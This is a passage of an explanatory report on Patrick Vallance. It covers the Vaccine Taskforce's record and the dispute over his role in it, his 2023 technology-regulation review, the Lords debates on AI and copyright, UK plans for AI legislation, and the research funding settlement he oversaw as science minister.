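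The outcome was much better than the experts' estimate implied. The National Audit Office reported that the regulator had approved four vaccines by the end of October 2021, all of them among the seven. If each of the seven had an independent 15% chance of success, the probability of four or more succeeding would have been about 1%. The experts may have been too pessimistic, or the vaccines may have succeeded together because they shared an approach that worked. The taskforce made a sensible bet on the information it had, but the results do not mean a similar portfolio would do as well in another field.

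### From purchase to vaccination

The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS gave the first dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December. The taskforce did not run the rollout. NHS England organised vaccination in England, and Public Health England stored and distributed the doses. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own programmes. Nadhim Zahawi became minister for vaccine deployment on 28 November 2020, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), after the taskforce had signed its five contracts.

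The split caused problems at first. In June 2020 Public Health England warned that the taskforce's senior boards did not always include people with experience of running vaccination programmes. By August, three health bodies had each set up its own deployment board. The NHS gained a regular senior seat on the taskforce's programme board only in September, when the health secretary put one NHS official in charge of deployment.

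Deployment cost about three-quarters as much as the vaccines. By the end of October 2021 the government had spent £5.6 billion, including £2.9 billion on vaccines and £2.2 billion on deploying them, according to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) put the total funding available to March 2022 at £8.3 billion, of which the taskforce had £4.6 billion. By the end of October 2021 the NHS had given more than 87 million doses in England. About 4% of doses were wasted, the BBC reported, compared with the 20% planners had expected.

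In April 2026, the Covid-19 Inquiry published Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026) on vaccines and treatments. Its findings were much more favourable than those on lockdowns. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett praised the taskforce and the decision to fund vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. She also credited decades of earlier research, the regulator and the UK's capacity to run clinical trials. She cited a study estimating that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023 among people aged 25 or older. She separately credited the rollout's success to the people who planned and ran it, and noted lower take-up in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities.

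### Did Vallance lead it?

The government's July 2026 announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, says Vallance is best known for "his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and for "delivering the UK's vaccination programme". Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* repeats both claims as fact. Vallance led the taskforce only in its opening weeks, and he did not deliver the vaccination programme.

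Bingham says Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, originally led the taskforce. Their leadership ended in May 2020, before the government had signed any of the five contracts. Vallance's expert board held its last regular meeting on 3 July. In its opening statement to the Inquiry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), where Vallance was then a minister, called him "pivotal" to starting the taskforce but said he gave only occasional advice after Bingham's appointment. The NHS ran the vaccination programme, and Bingham says her taskforce was not responsible for it.

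Vallance's contribution was still substantial. He saw the need early, persuaded the centre of government to act and brought in people who knew how to develop drugs, including his successor. None of this was part of a chief scientific adviser's normal job, and he could do it largely because of his years at GSK. The Inquiry asked whether the taskforce would have existed under a different adviser. Jones said she could not be sure, since pressure on the health department might have led to a special unit anyway.

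His links to GSK also caused a dispute. In September 2020 it emerged that he held 43,111 GSK shares, worth about £600,000, from a deferred bonus. GSK was developing a Covid vaccine with Sanofi, and in July the government had signed a non-binding agreement for 60 million doses. Critics said Vallance stood to gain from a response based on vaccines. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, denied that there was a conflict of interest. A government spokesperson said that officials had dealt with Vallance's interests when he was appointed, and that ministers made the commercial decisions on vaccines without his input.

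The evidence about who chose the vaccines broadly supports that reply. Bingham's team made the recommendations and ministers approved the contracts. But Vallance had chaired the expert board and built relationships with several developers that spring, so the public had a reasonable interest in knowing about the shares. The government's defence in 2020 is also hard to reconcile with its claim in 2026, because if Vallance had no say in what the taskforce bought, he was not leading it when it made its most important decisions.

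### Later attempts to copy it

Vallance tried to extend the model to Covid treatments. He proposed a Therapeutics Taskforce, which the health department set up in May 2020, and pressed for an Antivirals Taskforce, which followed in April 2021. In the transcript of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's closing hearing, an advocate argues that the work on treatments was "slower" and "more bureaucratic" than the work on vaccines, and left behind people whose immune systems did not respond to vaccination. The advocate was arguing a case, and Hallett counted the discovery that dexamethasone worked as a major success. Even so, the comparison suggests that a taskforce needs high priority and generous funding as well as the right structure.

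Rishi Sunak's government first tried the Vaccine Taskforce's method on AI in April 2023, the month Vallance's term as chief scientific adviser ended. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and said it had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The unit was meant to build British capability, help public services use the technology and work on its safety. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and had direct access to the Prime Minister, as Bingham had.

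The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Hogarth recruited AI researchers and focused on testing these models for serious risks. In November 2023 this part of the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. DSIT kept the work on finding uses for AI in public services as a policy function.

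This is encouraging evidence for part of the method. A chair from outside government, with money and the Prime Minister's support, quickly assembled a technical team that has outlasted two prime ministers. But the team had a fairly narrow job and dealt with few AI companies. Its record is much weaker evidence about AI adoption, meaning the use of existing AI tools in public services and businesses, because the new institute did not take on that work. This does not prove that the adoption work had failed, since Sunak was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety and had his own reasons for concentrating on risk.

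### Whether the method suits AI adoption

The 2026 AI Taskforce again has the broader job, which includes AI adoption across the public sector. The July announcement draws the general lesson from the Vaccine Taskforce that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve a great deal. That lesson is reasonable but incomplete, because the vaccine unit had other advantages that are harder to reproduce.

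The Vaccine Taskforce's main task had a clear end point, which was to make a vaccine available by the end of 2020 if possible. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the Inquiry that this single, measurable objective was one reason for the taskforce's success. Johnson's other two aims were less precise, but it was clear whether the UK had a vaccine, and a regulator decided whether each one was safe and effective. AI adoption has no equivalent end point. A tool may save time in one office and create extra checking in another, and its supplier may replace the underlying model after staff have learned to use it.

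The vaccine unit also had to secure scarce doses from a few companies before other countries did. Many AI tools are already on sale, so the harder job is often making them work with an organisation's records, computer systems and staff. Hospitals, councils and schools have different needs and make many of their own decisions. In the vaccine programme, the NHS handled the equivalent work through an organisation that already ran 17 other vaccination programmes. The AI Taskforce can therefore learn more from the early quarrels over deployment than from the successful purchasing. If it chooses tools without involving the people who will use them, it may repeat the mistake that Public Health England complained about in 2020.

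Funding several AI projects at once could still help, but a single success would initially benefit fewer people. One successful vaccine could protect the whole country, so the Vaccine Taskforce cared most about the chance of at least one success. An AI tool that works in one hospital helps only that hospital until others adopt it. If seven projects each have a 15% chance of success, there is a 68% chance that at least one will succeed, but the expected number of successes is only about one. The government would need to stop failing projects early and spread the successful ones, and the Vaccine Taskforce offers least guidance on how to spread them.

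Other parts of the Vaccine Taskforce's method should be easier to apply to AI. The AI Taskforce can recruit specialists who understand the products, as Bingham did when she took the vaccine survey away from consultants. It can seek faster approval for spending while ministers still make the largest decisions. The July announcement gives it access to the Prime Minister but mentions no budget or new spending powers. Those did more to speed up the vaccine contracts than conversations with Johnson did.

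Ministers would also need to accept failures without an emergency to justify them. In 2020 people were dying of Covid every day, and few voters would have blamed the government for paying for a vaccine that did not work. A failed computer system in a hospital or benefits office is harder to defend, particularly if it harms someone who had no choice about using it.

The method would fit best if the AI Taskforce broke its work into smaller jobs, each with one service, one measurable result and one person in charge. It could then test several tools for the same task and drop those that did not help. The Vaccine Taskforce ended in September 2022, when permanent bodies took over its work, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. An AI project could likewise end once a service could run the tool itself, although wider AI adoption would continue.

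## What he has said about AI, its regulation and copyright

The AI Taskforce's approach will depend partly on what its chair thinks the government should do about AI. Vallance has spoken publicly on the subject since early 2023, but he was not always giving his own views. He reviewed technology regulation as chief scientific adviser, gave evidence to MPs shortly after leaving that post, and later answered for government policy as a minister. His evidence to MPs is the best guide to his own opinions, because at the time he did not work for the government and he said more than once that he was giving a personal view.

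### The 2023 review

In November 2022 Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced a programme of advice on regulating new technologies, which Vallance led. His first report, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, covered digital technologies and came out on 15 March 2023. Two technology entrepreneurs, Priya Lakhani and Matt Clifford, helped him. Clifford later wrote Labour's plan for AI.

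Vallance proposed that Britain regulate a technology differently as it matures. It should keep its rules flexible at first, even if they differ from other countries', then let firms experiment under supervision, and finally seek common international rules so that British companies can sell abroad. This sequence is harder to follow for AI than for drones, which the review also covered, because a new AI model can go straight into banking or medicine, where strict rules already apply.

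He found four problems with the existing regulatory system. More than ten regulators covered digital technologies, and their demands could overlap or conflict. Technology often changed faster than they could respond. They struggled to compete with private companies for AI specialists. They also had no clear reward for approving something new, which could lead them to put reducing risk above supporting innovation.

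His first recommendation was a regulatory sandbox for AI, shared by several regulators and running within six months. In a sandbox, a firm tests a new product on real customers for a limited time while regulators supervise and relax some rules. Vallance wanted the sandbox to be supported by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for communications, data protection, competition and finance. These regulators might otherwise give the same firm different answers. They would commit to a joint decision at the end of each test and share the lessons with other companies. Vallance suggested starting with areas where the rules were unclear, such as AI medical devices and generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

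Firms in the sandbox would face no risk of fines or liability. Vallance asked its designers to consider consumer protection early, but he did not say who would compensate a customer harmed by a product being tested.

Vallance wanted the government to settle how copyright law applied to text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, including to train AI models. British law allowed such copying without permission only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government had proposed allowing it for any purpose, but it promised to reconsider after a Lords committee raised the concerns of the creative industries, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Pro-innovation regulation of digital technologies* (2023). Vallance recommended finding ways to enable mining "for any purpose", including of publicly available copyrighted work.

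He recommended that developers be allowed to train a model on a novel, but that the novelist still be able to act if the model reproduced it. He argued that restricting training data would put British AI firms at a disadvantage. He also recommended labels on AI-altured images, clearer guidance for AI firms on their legal duties, and tools to help creators enforce their rights. His recommendations did not guarantee creators payment for the use of their work in training, which later became one of their main complaints.

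Vallance's third AI recommendation was to give companies more access to public-sector data. The government would choose pressing problems in public services, invite companies to submit competing solutions, and quickly supply the data they needed. He acknowledged privacy concerns and suggested technologies that let organisations exchange data at lower risk. Separately, he asked the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to clarify who is responsible for personal data when one company uses another's AI system, and when the supplier may reuse that data to improve its models.

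He ended by warning against regulating new digital technologies too early. He attributed this view to industry, which has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and the report offers little independent evidence for it. In the meantime, he wanted officials and regulators to build expertise quickly so that they could write good rules "at the right time".

### What became of his recommendations

HM Government (2023) accepted all the recommendations the same month. Progress on the ones about AI was slower than Vallance had wanted:

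| Recommendation | Response in March 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| AI sandbox within six months | Work with regulators to start immediately | Advice service opened in April 2024 |
| Clear policy on copyright and generative AI | Code of practice promised by the summer | New consultation in December 2024 |
| More industry access to public data | Data Marketplace for government users by 2025, with wider access to be explored | National Data Library at an early stage in January 2025 |
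| Avoid regulating too early | Principle accepted | Consultation on AI legislation in preparation in July 2025 |

Vallance had recommended enabling mining, but the government responded on copyright by proposing that AI firms and rights holders negotiate a code. A firm that signed it could expect rights holders to offer it a "reasonable licence". The proposal kept the principle that developers need permission, though ministers said they might legislate if the talks failed. The question was still unresolved when Labour came to power.

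In an answer published by UK Parliament, the Treasury later cited the AI white paper, which set out four options for a sandbox, as evidence of progress. By February 2025 Vallance was the minister answering such questions. When a peer asked what the government was doing to deliver his review, he cited the AI and Digital Hub, which had opened in April 2024, and a law on automated vehicles (UK Parliament's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2025)). The hub gives firms advice from several regulators in one place, which helps with the problem of conflicting answers but does not relax any rules. It opened about seven months after his deadline for the sandbox.

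In May 2023 an MP asked Vallance about a delay to another of his recommendations, on licences for satellite launches. He replied that it was "much easier to write a review than to implement the solution".

Angela McLean, his successor as chief scientific adviser, took over the rest of the programme, as HM Government (2023) noted in its response to her final recommendations that November. Her report on issues common to all technologies, also part of HM Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, returned to incentives. She advised on how to encourage regulators to take risks without weakening public safety, and reviewed their duty to consider economic growth.

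A similar issue came up when Vallance was a minister, over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The bill gave the Information Commissioner a duty relating to innovation, and Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, tried to amend it. Vallance told the Lords on 28 January 2025 that the commissioner would remain independent and decide how to apply the duty (Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025)). He added that innovation would not come at the expense of protecting personal data. So the duty should matter most when the commissioner can choose between several ways to protect people equally well.

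### Jobs, truth and unexpected behaviour

Vallance spoke more freely about AI in the weeks after he left office. On 26 April 2023 he took questions from the former science minister David Willetts at a Foundation for Science and Technology event. According to Duckett's *The importance of engineers and not strangling AI*, he predicted "extreme disruption in the workplace" on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He thought schools would have to change and many workers would need new skills. He also feared an ill-informed backlash that could hold back useful advances, as he believed had happened with gene editing and nanotechnology.

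A week later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him what its inquiry into AI should examine (*Sir Patrick Vallance—Valedictory*, 2023). He described three dangers. The most immediate was that people would be unable to tell what was true, and he suggested labelling some material as made by AI.

Vallance expected AI to have a large effect on jobs, but not necessarily a bad one in the long run. He said output fell at first in the Industrial Revolution, while people moved into new kinds of work, and then grew. He wanted the government to identify the jobs most at risk and plan retraining early. In medicine, he hoped AI would give patients more time with their doctors. That also depends on employers, since a hospital could instead use the time saved to see more patients or employ fewer staff.

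The third danger was that AI systems might "do things that you really did not expect". He thought this might be a longer-term problem and noted that people disagreed about how far it could go. He advised the MPs to find out which assumptions led experts to different conclusions. This was the closest he came at the hearing to discussing loss of control, the fear that people could become unable to direct or stop an advanced AI system. He did not say how likely he thought it was.

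Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked Vallance whether people who wanted to pause AI development were wrong, since China would carry on regardless. Vallance said that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem sensible. He rejected a pause by one country but did not say whether he would support one that all the leading countries observed. He also said that no country could protect itself alone and that there had to be an international position on AI.

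Vallance said he personally would not regulate "the advance of the technology" but would look hard at how people applied it. When Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked about rules on what goes into AI models, he replied that over-regulating inputs at that stage would probably stifle innovation.

Vallance also doubted that the British state should build a large language model to rival those of the biggest companies. He compared the idea to past attempts to invent a new internet, though he added that he might be wrong. He thought Britain needed to be able to use other people's models, examine them and find their weaknesses. The AI Security Institute now does much of the testing he described. Labour has since put money into "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability under British control. This does not clearly contradict him, because Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records a government spokesman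 saying that the aim is resilience and strategic advantage rather than complete self-reliance.

On copyright, Vallance compared AI to a painter who has looked at other people's pictures and been influenced by them, but has not necessarily copied them. He asked how much influence was acceptable for an AI system and at what point it became copying. The comparison is less helpful on training, because a developer usually has to copy a work to train a model on it, while a painter can look at a picture without copying it. Vallance hoped that watermarks, or hidden marks in digital files, would eventually show which works a model had used, but he said the technology was not ready.

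### The copyright dispute

The Labour government published its own proposals on copyright and AI on 17 December 2024. Its preferred option would let AI developers mine copyrighted works unless the rights holders had opted out, a step the government called "rights reservation". Vallance defended this plan in the Lords, where it met strong opposition.

On 28 January 2025 peers defeated the government by 145 votes to 126 (Alliance News, *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI*, 2025). They backed amendments from Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, that aimed to help creators enforce their existing copyright. She said ministers were "hooked on the delusion" that Britain's interests matched those of Silicon Valley (quoted in Willison, *Baroness Kidron's speech regarding UK AI legislation*, 2025).

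Two days later Lord Foster of Bath, a Liberal Democrat, asked what the government had done to assess the effect of its plan on creators (Hansard, *Creative Industries*, 2025). He thought the answer was "little or none". He also asked Vallance whether any workable opt-out existed, and whether AI companies had promised to pay for licences if they got the exception they wanted.

Vallance replied that the government had published a 22-page assessment of its options, which an independent committee had given a green rating. He admitted that it contained little data on the economic effects and said the consultation was partly meant to collect some. The government had therefore chosen a preferred option before it could estimate the cost to creators.

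He presented the plan as a way to give creators more control, "quite the opposite of theft". He argued that many creators, especially those who were new or worked alone, held rights they could not enforce in practice. The plan also aimed to make developers more open about which works they used and to give them legal access to good training material. He promised that the government would not go ahead unless the opt-out was simple, effective and available to rights holders of every size.

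Several peers doubted that any opt-out could meet this test. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the company that owns the *Telegraph*, said no country had a working system. He added that more than 40% of the top 100 English-language news websites did not block any of the programs that collect material for AI, although those sites had more money and expertise than most creators.

Lord Freyberg, an independent peer and artist, said that an artist might opt out on her own website, but a museum visitor could photograph her work and post it on a social network that allowed AI training, where her opt-out would not apply. He also said the median income of visual artists had fallen by 47% since 2010, to £12,500, so few could afford to spend much time tracking down copies.

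Vallance accepted that the existing tools were "not good enough yet" but said they were improving quickly. As chair of the Natural History Museum, he had seen staff try to stop outsiders taking its data. He hoped better watermarks, common standards and some regulation would give individuals a system they could use, with a way to be paid without going to court.

Vallance did not answer peers' questions about whether AI companies had promised to buy licences, or what would happen to works they had already used. He also did not offer creators a formal role in deciding whether the opt-out worked. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked him to withdraw the preferred option. Vallance said the government would revise its assessment in light of the evidence, but could not commit to legislation during a consultation.

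The peers also disagreed about how much the law could achieve. Clement-Jones said it already required commercial developers to obtain licences, and noted that OpenAI had signed agreements with several publishers. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, worried about enforcement. A creator must first show that a developer used a particular work, and then establish which country the training took place in. A company could also train its model in a country with weaker rules.

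Camrose's argument supports a duty to disclose training data more than it supports an exception. Without disclosure, creators cannot enforce the existing law or check whether a developer has respected an opt-out. An exception would remove some legal risk from training in Britain, but companies might still train elsewhere for cheaper electricity or more computing power.

Vallance kept to the same position in February 2025, when he told peers that control, transparency and access "go hand in hand" and that creators should receive recognition and reward (Parallel Parliament). Asked in a written question for analysis showing that copyright law had held back AI adoption, he cited the government's discussions with interested groups and their comments on creators' difficulty in controlling the use of their work (Parallel Parliament).

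The Commons repeatedly overturned Kidron's amendments. By 2 June 2025 copyright was the only part of the bill the two Houses still disagreed on, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The bill then became law and gave the government until March 2026 to report on copyright. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the Lords communications committee published its own recommendations the week before. Parliament was still debating the issue three years after Vallance had called for a clear position "rapidly".

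### Public data

Vallance was more cautious about public data as a minister than he had been in his review. Kidron and Lord Tarassenko proposed legal safeguards for data held in the public interest and for the National Data Library, a planned service for making better use of government data. Vallance replied in January 2025 that it was too early to legislate specifically for the library (Hansard). He said the government "must not betray the trust of people" whose data it held, and wanted the public sector to receive a fair return when others used the data. Kidron agreed with his aims but pointed out that looking after the data would be expensive.

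She pressed him again in July 2025, asking him to promise that international technology companies would not get valuable public datasets before Parliament had seen the terms. Vallance did not promise this, but spoke about the government's new £500 million sovereign AI unit and a planned exchange that would make creative work easier to license.

### One AI law or many regulators

On 21 July 2025 Lord Holmes asked Vallance about the government's plans for AI legislation. Vallance said ministers were preparing a consultation, and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems because "they are the experts". Under this approach, which the previous government also favoured, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banking. The main alternative is a single law covering AI across the economy, like the one the European Union has adopted.

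The case for existing regulators is that an AI model's danger depends on how it is used. A chatbot's mistake may not matter much in a recipe but could be fatal in a recommended dose of medicine. A specialist regulator already knows what can go wrong in its field and can update its guidance without waiting for Parliament. Vallance also noted that critics had found faults in the EU's law, and said he thought the EU itself wanted to change parts of it. Camrose had just told the House that more than 150 European businesses had asked for a pause in the law's introduction.

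Holmes pointed to a weakness in this approach. An employer might use AI to reject job applicants who never learn that a computer made the decision, and no regulator is specifically responsible for recruitment. Equality and data protection law still apply, but rejected applicants can't use them without knowing what happened. Vallance's review had found that regulators overlapped, lacked AI specialists and had different powers. These problems make it harder to rely on the current system without more money and coordination, but they do not prove that a single law would be better, since a new regulator would also need specialists.

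The most capable models raise a different problem because some of their risks span several industries. Criminals could use the same model to attack a bank, a hospital and a power company. Each regulator could tell the organisations it oversees to improve their defences, but none is responsible for deciding whether the developer should release the model.

Viscount Colville of Culross, an independent peer, raised this issue in the July debate. He said Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model without the safety information it had promised to publish under a voluntary agreement, and asked whether the law should require safety tests. Vallance said the government took safety seriously and described how the AI Security Institute worked with companies to find weaknesses in their models. He did not say whether he favoured compulsory testing. Clement-Jones wanted faster action because criminals and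 hostile states were already using AI. Vallance agreed it was urgent but said "it would be very wrong to try to rush this".

His answers that day allowed for existing regulators to handle most uses of AI and for a new bill to deal with matters that affected AI as a whole. This combination would cover the gap better than either approach alone, but it depended on the government introducing the bill. Kidron remarked that the government had already pushed back the timetable.

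Clement-Jones argued for binding legislation again on 8 January 2026. Lord Leong, who answered for the government in place of Vallance, said that most regulation should apply at the point where people use AI. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose models "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had many layers, from computer hardware to data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

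The government sounded less committed to a broad law by 3 March 2026. Vallance appeared before the Lords science committee that day with Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Emran Mian, the department's top official. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a former minister in the department, asked what the AI Security Institute could do if it found something "really dangerous" in a model. Mian said the institute relied on cooperation with developers, who had responded well to its findings. Jones then asked whether the government would act case by case instead of creating an overall legal duty, and Kendall said yes (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)).

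Kendall gave the example of AI chatbots, some of which fell outside the online safety law's rules on illegal content, a gap the government planned to close. Acting on one problem at a time lets ministers respond to clear evidence of harm as a danger develops, but it offers less protection if a model could cause serious damage the first time somebody misuses it.

Vallance did not speak during this exchange, so it does not show whether he thought a broader law was unnecessary.

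### The Regulatory Innovation Office

The government put Vallance's preferred approach into practice by setting up the Regulatory Innovation Office within DSIT in October 2024. The office is meant to help new products through the regulatory system by finding rules or procedures that hold up useful technology and persuading the responsible bodies to change them. It does not replace the existing regulators.

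This addresses two of the problems in the 2023 review: regulators overlap, and they aren't rewarded for approving new things. An office that hears from many firms can notice when several are stuck at the same point, while each regulator may see only its own part of the process. It may do less about the shortage of specialists, since regulators still have to recruit and pay their own staff.

Vallance told peers in July 2025 that the office was working with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum on tools to help businesses and investors understand digital regulation. In March 2026 he said it was looking at regulatory barriers across government. He did not, in either statement, name an AI product that had reached users sooner because of the office.

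Mian told the Lords committee that Vallance's department had also consulted AI companies on a proposed AI Growth Lab, asking where regulation might be hindering their growth. A similar question was behind the sandbox Vallance had wanted in 2023. Companies can readily identify delays, but they have less reason to point out which rules protect the public.

The review suggested that ministers consider setting targets for innovation and monitoring progress. For the Regulatory Innovation Office, useful measures might include how long regulators take to decide and how many products reach the market. The Office would also need to count any harm those products caused, because the fastest way for regulators to meet a speed target would be to approve everything.

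### Electricity and water

Peers also questioned Vallance about AI's use of resources. On 8 July 2025 the Bishop of Oxford asked how the government would measure and regulate data centres' energy and water use. Vallance said data centres accounted for about 2.5% of current energy consumption. He expected their electricity use to rise from 7 to 62 terawatt-hours by 2050, which would be about a tenth of the national total.

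He relied mainly on planning and better technology to limit AI's environmental impact. Bidders for AI growth zones, the areas the government has chosen for large data centres, had to show how much water they needed and confirm that the local supplier could provide it. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a target for AI to save more carbon than it produced by 2030. Vallance did not adopt one, but cited research in the journal *Nature* suggesting that AI could save slightly more energy across industry than it used, and said a working group was studying the sector's sustainability. The local checks matter more to people living near a data centre, because any energy savings elsewhere would not relieve a local water shortage.

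In March 2026, speaking as an energy minister, he told the Lords committee about a new project on AI in the energy system. Lucy Yu was leading the work, which would examine the whole system to find where AI could change it and was due to report that summer. This was his only contribution to the committee's discussion of AI governance and the use of AI in government.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

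Vallance's basic approach to regulation changed little. He preferred to control how people use AI rather than restrict its development, and he wanted existing regulators to handle most of the regulation. He also wanted the government to have enough expertise to test other people's models. He held these views before he joined the Labour government, so they were probably his own as well as its policy.

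His position on copyright moved towards the creators. In 2023 he wanted to enable mining for any purpose and did not propose an opt-out. By 2025 he was defending an exception that creators could opt out of, and had promised not to introduce it until the technology worked. It is unclear whether he had changed his mind or was explaining a compromise that other ministers had reached. He was already interested in technical solutions such as watermarks before the dispute.

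He also moved from warning against early regulation to preparing a consultation on an AI bill, though he still wanted to avoid haste. That caution contrasts with the rule he drew from the pandemic, to act earlier than feels comfortable. He could argue that the cases differ because infections were doubling within days and the government could lift restrictions later, while a badly written law might last for years. But AI capabilities also advance quickly, and Vallance has not explained in these statements how the government would know it had waited too long.

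Vallance has said much more about the benefits and everyday problems of AI than about the most serious risks of frontier models. In 2023 he recognised that AI systems might behave in unexpected ways, and in 2025 he told peers that the world needed to be "very vigilant" as models advanced. He did not discuss in detail how people might lose control of an AI system or what evidence would justify stopping its development. This may be partly because he was the science minister and colleagues led on AI policy. He made all these statements before Burnham's AI safety proposals of November 2026, so they do not show what he thinks of those proposals.

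## What he did as science minister: research money and AI in laboratories

While Vallance was a minister, colleagues led on AI policy, but he was responsible for research funding. He could change more there than elsewhere in his brief, although the Treasury, his secretary of state and UKRI all made decisions he could only try to influence.

### How research money reaches a laboratory

The Treasury sets departments' budgets, including public research money, several years ahead in a spending review. A science minister can argue for more research money, but the Chancellor decides. DSIT then divided its share among public bodies. About two-thirds went to UKRI, and the next largest part paid for British membership of European Union research programmes.

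UKRI passes money to universities in two main ways. Its Research England branch pays English universities a block grant called quality-related funding, which they can spend on any research they like. The research councils, which each cover a group of subjects such as medicine or engineering, pay for particular projects. Scientists send in proposals, other experts assess them, and the council funds the best.

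The Haldane principle is a convention that ministers do not choose between individual research projects. They can decide how much money goes to broad purposes and which problems they want researchers to work on. In March 2026 Vallance told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Haldane, the politician the principle is named after, had also distinguished general research, which academics' curiosity should drive, from specific research, which departments could request when they needed it. On this reading, ministers have a legitimate say over a large part of the budget.

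DSIT gave itself more influence in October 2025, when it announced a more flexible way of managing research money. It could carry some funds into a later year, move a programme's unspent money, and cut back work that was not delivering results.

### The 2025 settlement

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, presented her spending review on 11 June 2025. It included a promise of an "above-inflation increase" in research and development (R&D) funding, quoted in the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). Planned R&D spending across all departments totalled £86 billion over the four years to 2029-30, rising from £20.4 billion to £22.6 billion a year.

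*R&D in the 2025 Spending Review* (2025), by the advocacy group Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), compares the departmental R&D budgets that the Treasury had published. Only those of DSIT and the Ministry of Defence rose in cash terms. The others stayed flat, which would reduce their real value by about 7.6% over four years if inflation averaged 2%.

The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet* credits Vallance with securing the largest R&D settlement ever, and puts DSIT's allocation at £13.9 billion in 2025-26 and £15.2 billion in 2029-30. The first figure matches the R&D budget that DSIT (2025) published that April. The second is consistent with the department's plan to spend £58.5 billion over the four years, an average of £14.6 billion a year. In cash, the increase is:

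15.2 ÷ 13.9 = 1.094, or about 9.4%

Prices will also rise over those four years. With inflation at 2% a year, the increase in what the money can buy is:

1.094 ÷ 1.02⁴ = 1.01, or about 1%

At 2.5% inflation, the same settlement would be a real cut of about 1%, so the "record" is mostly in cash terms. Wellcome argued in *Spending Review 2025* that the £86 billion was not ambitious, and pointed out that research funding within the overseas aid budget would halve.

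This calculation leaves out an earlier increase. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Reeves's first Budget had raised DSIT's R&D funding by 8.5% in real terms. The £13.9 billion already included that increase, so the 2025 settlement mainly protected the previous year's gain.

Little of that first gain reached UKRI. Its budget for 2025-26 was about £8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before and a cut after inflation, according to CaSE's *DSIT allocations confirm strong overall settlement but tight UKRI finances*. The budget is set to rise to nearly £10 billion by 2029-30, but CaSE expected it to stay roughly flat in real terms in the later years.

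The detailed plan that DSIT (2025) published in October raises annual funding for ARIA, the high-risk research agency where Vallance had been a director, from £184 million to £400 million. The AI Security Institute's budget falls from £66 million to £60 million and stays there for four years, which DSIT said would maintain its current work. Inflation would reduce what the institute could do with that money as the models it tests became more capable.

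It is hard to tell how much of the settlement was due to Vallance. Reeves set the total, and Kyle represented the department in Cabinet. Vallance could make the case for research funding with unusual authority because he had run both a large company's research and the government's scientific advice, but his discussions with the Treasury are not public.

### Three purposes for UKRI's money

His mark is clearer on how UKRI divides its budget. In 2025 DSIT set three purposes for research spending, which ministers call "buckets": research driven by scientists' curiosity, research on government and social priorities, and support for innovative companies. A fourth pot pays for training, shared facilities and other things that serve all three. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives these plans, in millions of pounds:

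| Purpose | 2026-27 | 2029-30 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | 14,484 |
| Government and social priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | 8,320 |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | 7,366 |
| Shared training, facilities and other costs | 2,004 | 2,227 | 8,416 |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | 38,586 |

Vallance argued that the division would protect basic research, telling the Lords that "once you lose that, you lose it for a very long time". When the councils had separate, smaller budgets, they attracted little attention in government. Once UKRI combined those budgets into one very large sum, people wanted to know where the money went. Vallance had seen companies decide they could do without basic research for a while, and feared that a government would do the same.

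He expected research on government priorities to be more disciplined, with deadlines, clear benefits and a route into public services or companies. He also wanted to make it easier for research to combine subjects. He said AI could change every academic field but did not fit within any one research council.

Lord Stern, an economist on the committee, worried that UKRI would replace rigid subject divisions with equally rigid buckets. He thought the most interesting research moved back and forth between theory and application. Vallance accepted the risk and said UKRI would need to move money between the buckets. That flexibility is useful, but it also weakens the protection he wanted for curiosity-driven research, because UKRI can move money out of that bucket.

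The figures only partly support his claim that curiosity-driven research was growing. He pointed to grants for projects that scientists propose themselves, which would rise from £737 million a year to £866 million by 2029-30. UKRI plans to spend £815 million on these grants in 2026-27, so most of the growth comes at the start, and later increases roughly match inflation of 2%. Total spending in the curiosity-driven research bucket falls slightly in cash terms, partly because UKRI is reclassifying some funds into other buckets. UKRI is also phasing out some smaller funds for English universities and putting more into project grants, so part of the later growth replaces money that universities used to receive through those funds.

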